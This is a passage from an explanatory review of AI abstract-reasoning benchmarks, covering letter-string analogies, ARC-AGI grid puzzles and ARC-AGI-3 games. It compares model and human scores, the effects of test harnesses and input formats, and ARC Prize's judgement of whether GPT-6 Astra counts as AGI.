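GPT-4o easily beat the children in the Latin alphabet but fell well behind them with symbols. The children found some puzzles hard in every alphabet, especially those in which a letter moved backwards, but changing the alphabet made no significant difference to how well they did.

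Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. All four did worse at two places than at one, which fits the counting explanation. But Claude 3.5 did well on these questions in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. It could evidently read the order of the symbols but often failed to use it in the puzzle. The models also gave literal answers, such as ijd in the first example, in 5 to 21% of cases, while the adults and children almost never did.

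In a small follow-up test, Stevenson and colleagues rearranged the symbols to match the order of the numerical codes that computers use for characters, a change a person would hardly notice. Claude 3.5's score rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its Greek score, while GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. Some of Claude's trouble therefore came from the original order of the symbols rather than from symbols in general.

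The models had at most ten tokens for each answer, so they could not write out any working. The study is therefore good evidence that the direct answers of 2024 models depended on a familiar alphabet in a way that children's answers did not. It can't show how well a model would do if it had time to work through the list, as the children could.

### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer models do far better with shuffled letters. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five of them in November on the alphabet that Hodel and West had used, with 600 puzzles for each length of step:

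| | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues tested no people. They cite a score of 51.5% for the people who attempted the two-place puzzles in Webb and colleagues' study, and four of the five models beat that score. It is a modest standard, since those people were paid volunteers who spent at most ten minutes on the whole experiment. But GPT-5.4's scores are high enough to almost rule out a weakness on these puzzles, whether in counting or in abstraction.

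The other models were still weak on two-place puzzles with an out-of-place letter, where Kimi K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. GPT-4 with code had scored zero on these puzzles, often because it followed a different but valid rule. The newer models may have done the same, and such answers would have counted as wrong because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer.

The high scores may again be due to familiarity, since Hodel and West's puzzles had been public for about three years and may have been in the newer models' training data. Webb and colleagues had checked for this by testing a version of GPT-4 that could run code on a second shuffled alphabet, and it did about equally well. Long and colleagues used only one alphabet. They also don't say whether the models could run code, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 kept track of the letters' positions in its own reasoning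 or used a program.

The older models did worst on the symbol alphabets, but nobody seems to have tested a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 on an invented alphabet of this kind, with code switched off and people solving the same puzzles for comparison. This is the most important test still missing. Long and colleagues did not use symbol alphabets, and the newest models in Stevenson and colleagues' study date from 2024.

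## Grid puzzles solved from a few examples

Letter-string puzzles use only a handful of rules, so a model's training data may include all of them. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which almost every puzzle has its own rule. He published 800 of its 1,000 puzzles and held back the rest for testing. In March 2025 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs yearly contests on these puzzles, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format.

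Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People usually work with the coloured grids, while language models usually receive rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour.

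Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, made easier puzzles of the same kind, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside". In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes, and the second contains all but two of them. A solver has to group the cells into shapes, notice which two are missing, and work out that they were the highest and lowest in the grid. The solver then removes the highest and lowest shapes from the new grid and leaves everything else where it was.

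The puzzle requires no language or facts about the world, but the solver has to treat a patch of colour as an object and understand "above" and "below". Other puzzles need counting, comparison or symmetry. All the puzzles also assume that a simple rule is better than a complicated one that fits equally well. Chollet chose this knowledge to be as close as possible to what people are born with, so that schooling and culture would not decide the result.

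He wanted such puzzles because he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than as skill itself. A system can become skilled at almost any single task if its developers give it enough training or build in enough of their own knowledge. His formula for intelligence, without its weights, is

$$\text{average over tasks of}\ \ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

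Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Nobody can calculate these quantities for a commercial LLM. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* instead measures efficiency by plotting scores against the cost per puzzle. This is a rather different measure because it counts the computing a system uses to answer but not what it learned in training.

### From 3% to 91%

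Early language models were poor at these puzzles. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on ConceptARC, and that the version of GPT-4 that accepted images did worse still. The 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85% on 100 secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the best entry got about 54%. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

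On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for an early version of o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort, which used about 172 times as much computing power. The version OpenAI released four months later scored 53% at medium effort. It scored 3% on the new ARC-AGI-2, where people averaged 60%. At least two people had solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle within two attempts.

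These are some of the later scores on ARC-AGI-2:

| Date | System | Kind | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | General-purpose | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | NVARC | Built for the contest | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | General-purpose | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | Built for the contest | 91.25% | – |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026), which cites ARC Prize. General-purpose models kept improving after that, and in February 2026 Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

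Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, with a budget that ARC Prize gives as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize tests them on a separate "semi-private" set of puzzles, and their runs can cost much more. Because of these differences, small gaps between contest and commercial scores mean little.

ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles, and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles, so remembered answers can't explain it. The systems may still have trained on many similar puzzles. Under Chollet's definition, that would reduce the credit they deserve but not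 eliminate it, because each new puzzle still has its own rule.

### How the contest systems work

A system has to find a rule $f$ that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and then apply it to the new grid:

$$f(x_1) = y_1,\ \dots,\ f(x_k) = y_k, \qquad \text{answer} = f(x_{\text{new}})$$

A program can quickly check a candidate rule against the given pairs without human help, so it can try a great many candidates and reject those that fail. But several rules may fit the given pairs and still give different answers for the new grid.

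The best entry of 2024 used a fine-tuned LLM with *test-time training*, meaning it trained a little further on the puzzles it was about to answer. It also trained on altered copies of known puzzles, which gave it far more examples than Chollet had made. By 2025 the main idea was what *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop. The system proposes a solution to each puzzle, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it.

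*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the 2026 contest. It uses an open Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of the model separately write and test programs that transform the grids. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, but a separate private ranking decided the prizes. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of design, training and computing choices.

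Such a score is evidence about an LLM and its harness together. Frieder's harness made the model write and test programs. A person might also choose this method, but the model did not have to think of it. One of the submissions also used extra training by trial and error.

Much simpler systems have done surprisingly well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, close to the 12.6% that the third-placed team of 2025 scored on the private set. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. It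 solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by LLM standards, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

None of these small systems could write an email or plan a holiday. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 may be good tests of one component of intelligence, but a high score can't establish that a system is generally intelligent. The very low scores of early 2025 models were more informative, because they showed that those models lacked something most people have.

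### Right answers from unintended rules

A score also doesn't show which rule a system found. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell (2025), therefore asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 test grids of ConceptARC and compared them with people who had done the same puzzles in an earlier study.

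In the puzzle with the missing shapes, for example, Claude gave the intended rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which did not fit the examples.

In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude said to find the least frequent digits, sort them, and take the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. The following rows are made up, but they show how both rules can fit the same examples:

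| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 4 2 4 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 3 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 7 2 | 7 | 5 |

If the first two rows were the examples, Claude's rule would fit them. A person would still reject it, because it is needlessly complicated and the digits are only labels for colours. In the real puzzle, Claude's rule happened to produce the right answer.

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. These are the rules behind the correct answers, in per cent, when the models received digits and could run Python code:

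| | Intended rule | Fits the examples, but unintended | Does not fit the examples | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were unclear or missing. Leaving those out raises the figure to 9%, and counting them all as unintended or wrong would raise it to 26%. It seems very unlikely that they all were, since people who describe a rule vaguely have often understood it, but the true gap could be somewhat smaller than 20 points.

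The people also saw coloured pictures, while the models were given digits. A person given only rows of digits might well look for patterns in the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the stated rules undermine that inference whatever people would do with digits. This seems right, but it is a narrower claim than saying the models are worse at abstraction.

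Some of the unintended rules did not involve the digits. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. This works fairly often because the shapes on top often cover cells of those underneath, but it would fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they checked, which is reassuring but does not prove that the model used the rule. When they gave each model 48 of the test grids three times, its stated rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56% of the grids. A person who understood a puzzle would presumably give much the same rule each time.

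### Screenshots, digits and symbols

How a puzzle reaches a model can matter more than how hard it is. In one case reported in 2025, a version of Claude failed an ARC puzzle when it received screenshots. It solved the same puzzle as text, laid out so that each cell became one token. One puzzle proves little, but Beger and colleagues found the same effect on all 480 grids. These are the percentages of correct answers at medium reasoning effort:

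| | Digits | Digits, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

Counting correct grids in the wrong format raises Claude's score from 60.2% to 72.5%. When the grids were given as digits, o3 did slightly better than people, but every model did far worse with images, which are what people saw.

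Most of this collapse seems to come from poor perception. A model that accepts images typically cuts them into small square patches, whose edges may not line up with the cells of the grid, and its training on images focuses mostly on what they contain rather than exactly where everything is. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. Python helped o3 because it let the model read the cells with image-processing software.

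The rules that the models stated support this explanation. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but the correct answer for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models found the intended rule in many puzzles they got wrong, so the scores with images understate their ability to abstract, whereas the scores with digits overstate it.

In a preliminary test on the public puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which leaves every rule intact. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that the model had adapted to the usual digits by training on ARC puzzles. Symbols may also be harder to handle for other reasons, such as how the tokeniser splits them, and changing the separators in a row of a's had a similar effect on counting.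 The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so it can't have relied entirely on numerical tricks.

### What a right answer shows

When the stated rule fits the examples but isn't the intended one, a right answer still shows that the model found a real regularity and applied it accurately, which takes some abstraction. But the regularity may hold only by accident, and a single answer doesn't show whether it would still hold if the colours or sizes changed. When the stated rule doesn't fit the examples, a right answer shows even less, because the model either was lucky or used another rule that it did not report.

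More test grids for the same rule would help separate these cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight open reasoning models, with the grids written as digits. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

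If the model had a 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten far less often:

$$0.635^{10} \approx 1\%$$

The model had evidently found a reliable rule for many of the puzzles. In the other 70% of puzzles where it got at least one grid right, it also made mistakes on others. A test with only one grid per puzzle would have counted many of those puzzles as solved. Some of the errors may be slips in writing out a large grid rather than the result of a bad rule, and Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the model to state its rules.

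The results for counting suggest that such slips matter. In Beger and colleagues' study, o3 scored 80% on puzzles about counting, compared with 61% for people, but only 47% on puzzles about removing stray cells, compared with 89% for people. The answers to the counting puzzles were often very small grids, whereas removing stray cells meant copying out everything else. In the new counting puzzles, the counts appear as coloured stripes drawn over the original grid, and Qwen3.5-27B got only 33% right, its lowest score on any of the 16 concepts.

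Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside the model. They compared its internal states after the three examples to see whether puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar states than puzzles that did not. In a middle layer, they did in 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, and the figure was almost as high among puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore represents something about what the rule does as well as what the grid looks like. The researchers did not alter the states to see what would change, so it is unknown whether the model uses that information to answer.

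They also trained a small, 18-million-parameter model from scratch. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of cases. With 24 examples, it did so in 58%, well above any of the LLMs, which were given only three. Under Chollet's definition, that improvement would count for little as a sign of intelligence, because the extra skill came from extra experience.

The strongest models of late 2026 may rely on unintended rules much less than o3 did, but researchers cannot tell from a score of 91%. This is easier to investigate in systems that write programs, because the program that produces the answer is itself the rule. Researchers can read it and run it on recoloured or rearranged grids to see where it fails, without relying on the model's own description.

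## Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, tests whether a player can learn by experimenting. Unlike grid puzzles, which supply examples, its 135 small computer games come with no instructions, rules or stated goal, so the player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, though only with a harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

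### How a game works

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A language model receives the grid as text. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. After each action the player sees the new grid, or several grids in sequence if something has moved.

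According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, the designers kept letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose. The first level of each game is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Each game is named only by a four-character code, so players get no hints from the name.

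ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the public games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only patches of colour, and would probably start by pressing a key to find out which patch moves. A few more presses show which colours block the way, and completing the level shows what the goal was. The player also has to learn what happens on meeting a guard. Since nothing changes between turns, patrols move only when the player acts, so a careful player can learn their routes and plan around them. Nine of the 13 people who tried the game completed all nine levels.

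The grid puzzles tested the ability to work out a rule from evidence somebody else had chosen. In games without instructions, the player also has to decide what to try, guess the goal and plan a series of moves to reach it.

ARC Prize made only 25 of the games public and designed the other 110 to be different from them. It suspected that companies had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its earlier ones. In one reasoning trace, Gemini 3 called the digit 3 green and the digit 6 magenta. Those are the usual colours for those digits in ARC puzzles, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

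### Counting actions

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, so the score depends on how many actions a player needs. Suppose that the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions to complete it. Its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. One that takes twice the baseline number of actions gets 25%. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. The report gives the highest possible score for a level as 115%, although squaring 1.15 gives 132%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length between them without lowering its score.

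Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never completes the fourth. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.25}{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5} = \frac{3.75}{15} = 25\%$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15 or 40% here, so finishing the easy levels quickly doesn't make up for missing the hard ones. The overall score is the average over all games. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. By then, completing the level would earn only 4%.

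The baselines come from 486 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

The human score of 100% therefore means that each game was solved by at least two people, not that a typical person solves them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. One game was solved by all ten people who tried it, and another, sp80, by only two of 12.

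At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions the second-best player had needed. ARC Prize changed this to the median player's count in April because the old baseline depended too much on luck. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible however well someone played afterwards. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for each level from 100% to 115%, since a player who beat the baseline on all but one level had still scored below 100% overall. Together, the two changes raised the scores of people and models by only about half a percentage point.

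The median covers only the people who completed the level, so it is a stricter standard than the performance of the typical person who tried it. It can also be based on very few people. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, and under the technical report's rule the slower of them sets the baseline.

### From under 1% to 100%

These are some results, in per cent, on the 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With the standard harness, a model keeps only what it writes in its visible notes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, using features that the model's maker designed.

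| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1 |
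| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The later standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's *Results* gives each model's best score without naming the harness. The scores above 97% must come from the adapter, because the highest standard score was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences among the scores above 97% mean little.

Models that did well on grid puzzles could still do badly at the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November a smaller model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.6% on the same tests. Both models were good at finding a rule in prepared examples but did very badly when they had to collect the evidence themselves over many moves. At least for GPT-5.6, this was partly because it retained too little of its own earlier work.

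### What the standard harness discards

ARC Prize kept its official set-up simple so that it would measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the harness. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize gave the model no strategy or tools.

Early tests supported this policy. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on other games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but on another, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained methods that suited only some games. The tr87 result also shows that the model could read the grids well enough as text, so poor perception was not the obstacle it had been when models received ARC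 puzzles as images.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported ARC Prize's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which had scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI looked at GPT-5.6's games and found that much of the model's confusion came from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes:

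- **Lost reasoning.** The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 could see which moves it had made, with brief notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them. It therefore had to work out the game again on each turn.
- **Lost history.** Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for no more than 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game, vc33, takes people about 50 actions.

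OpenAI enabled two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the hidden reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

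Memory was therefore a large part of the problem, but not all of it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, well above GPT-5.6's improved score.

ARC Prize replied that one standard approach, without settings specific to any company, keeps comparisons fair. The Decoder reported that the two sides also disagreed over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features available for Claude. OpenAI's new result is hard to compare with the official ones because it comes from the public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the private games as much harder, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public ones as harder. GPT-5.6 did better on the public games, which fits the report's description.

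When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The table gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
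| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

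The drop from 35.2% at no effort to 17.5% at low effort is odd. This may be because Astra did more of its thinking in the visible reply when reasoning was off, and the standard harness keeps that reply. Some models did the same when counting rows of a's. It is also odd that the adapter helped so much at no effort, when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handled long conversations.

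ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

### A fair comparison with people

A person playing one of these games remembers the last move and the reason for it. With the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move, so it has to write down anything it will need later. ARC Prize wrote in April that humans and AI had received identical information. The games did show both the same things, but the people could also remember what they had been thinking.

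The provider adapter is therefore the better condition for comparing a model with a person. It may give the model a slight advantage, since people forget details and ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad. But it supplies only memory, so the model still has to discover the rules and the goal.

A comparison is much harder to defend as fair when the harness also supplies a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, two older Claude models reached 99% on the public games this way, and GPT-5.6 reached 95%. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which raised the totals somewhat. Even so, these models clearly could have played far better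 than their official scores suggested. But they had not come up with the method themselves, which ARC Prize's testers had to do.

Frieder's contest system falls in between. Its open Qwen model tries ideas in short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Tufa Labs won on the private games with 72.56%. Both systems ran within the contest's hardware limits, so good results did not require a commercial model.

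The standard harness is still useful for comparing models, because companies design their own adapters and outsiders can't read the reasoning an adapter preserves. Deciding what to write down is also a useful skill, and the rise from 62.7% to 70.3% between two versions of Astra suggests models are getting better at it.

### How Astra played

Astra's notes from the game s5i5 show how it kept track of what it had learned. The player turns, lengthens or shortens coloured parts by clicking controls elsewhere in the grid. Astra recorded the controls as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, meaning that clicking (39,4) shortens the part with colour 9, clicking (49,18) rotates a part, and clicking (59,11) lengthens the part with colour 14. It wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a series of changes to make in that order. In another game, wa30, its notes gave the turn number,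 the player's position, the direction the player faced, and that the player was carrying nothing.

Nobody had given Astra this notation. After discovering the rules by experiment, it had turned an unexplained picture into symbols that followed fixed rules, which is formalisation. The notes are also better evidence than the rules that models stated for grid puzzles, because the models might not have used the rules they stated. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward little besides its notes, so it could hardly have played well if they had been wrong.

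Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called the result vindicating. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that little is known about how the system works.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It then added one for combat and one for the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

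With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the strongest models had worked out a game, they generally completed it in about as few actions as people. Before launch, ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person.

This is good evidence that Astra learned from little experience of each game, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but it isn't a complete measure of efficiency. ARC Prize paid people for solving games, not for using few moves, and a person often finds it easier to press a key and see what happens than to think it through. A model can do a great deal of computing before each move without lowering its score. A company could also train a model on many similar games, even if the private games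 stay secret, and the action count would not include that practice.

On money, people were still far ahead. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each one solved. If people solved these games as often as the public ones, each solution cost about

$$\frac{\$12.78}{0.42} + \$5 \approx \$35$$

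so Astra cost roughly ten times as much. ARC Prize also estimated the electricity equivalent of the energy a tester's brain used, at 0.067 cents per game. That makes the gap look enormous, but Astra's price pays for hardware and the company's margin as well as power.

### ARC Prize's verdict

According to Constantin, OpenAI declared the "AGI era" on the basis of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, but did not accept that it was AGI. It argued that the games are a narrow test, because they have definite goals and fixed rules that always produce the same result, whereas real-world problems are often open-ended. Marcus agreed, and expected Astra to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks.

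As with the grid puzzles, a high score can't establish general intelligence, even though a low score can reveal something that a model lacks. Still, it is reasonable to suspect that ARC Prize moved the standard once a model had met it, because in April it had made the test sound like a test for AGI by calling its human data the "receipt" for its claim that AGI did not yet exist.

The standard was also largely on record beforehand. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* report defines beating the test as matching human efficiency on private games the system has never seen. It defines AGI separately, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It also calls the gap between AI and AGI a moving target that will need new tests as models improve. The harness did change after launch, which helped the models. Under the original policy of using only a minimal set-up, no model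 had reached 100% by December.

ARC Prize's definition has its own weakness, because no single test can cover every human skill and there will always be room for another. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 should arrive in early 2027 and will require players to create new ideas rather than apply known ones. So far, ARC Prize has justified each test by showing that ordinary people can do it without training. If most people can't do the new tasks, a model's failure on them would be weak evidence that it hasn't reached the human level.

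## Finding the rule behind a number sequence

The designers of the grid puzzles and games chose tasks that people can do without training. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), wanted a test that doesn't depend on human abilities. They give a model a sequence of numbers and ask for a formula or program that produces it. In their view, understanding a sequence means finding a short program that produces it and can predict what comes next. The best language model in their ranking scored 0.042 out of 1, and every model released after April 2025 scored zero.

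### Short programs and long lists

The *algorithmic complexity* of a sequence, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here x is the sequence, p is a program, ℓ(p) is the program's length, and U is the machine or programming language that runs it. Take the first 20 powers of two, starting from 1. One Python program lists them and another calculates them:

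- `print([1,2,4,8,…,262144,524288])`
- `print([2**i for i in range(20)])`

The first program, with every number typed out, has 96 characters. The second has 32, and changing its 20 to 21 adds the next number, 1,048,576. The first program can't be extended without working out the rule. But for only eight numbers, the first program would be shorter, with 29 characters to the second's 31.

In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) calculated a similar saving in bits for the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Listing the first 34 takes 759 bits. The rule takes 22: four for its general form, 12 for its three coefficients and six for the starting numbers, 0 and 1.

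K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but this amount can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other (Hernández-Orallo, 2026, *Artificiality's First Exam*). For a short sequence, that could outweigh everything else that affects K. There is also no general way to calculate K, because no procedure can always certify that a program is the shortest (Silva, 2026, *The program is still there*).

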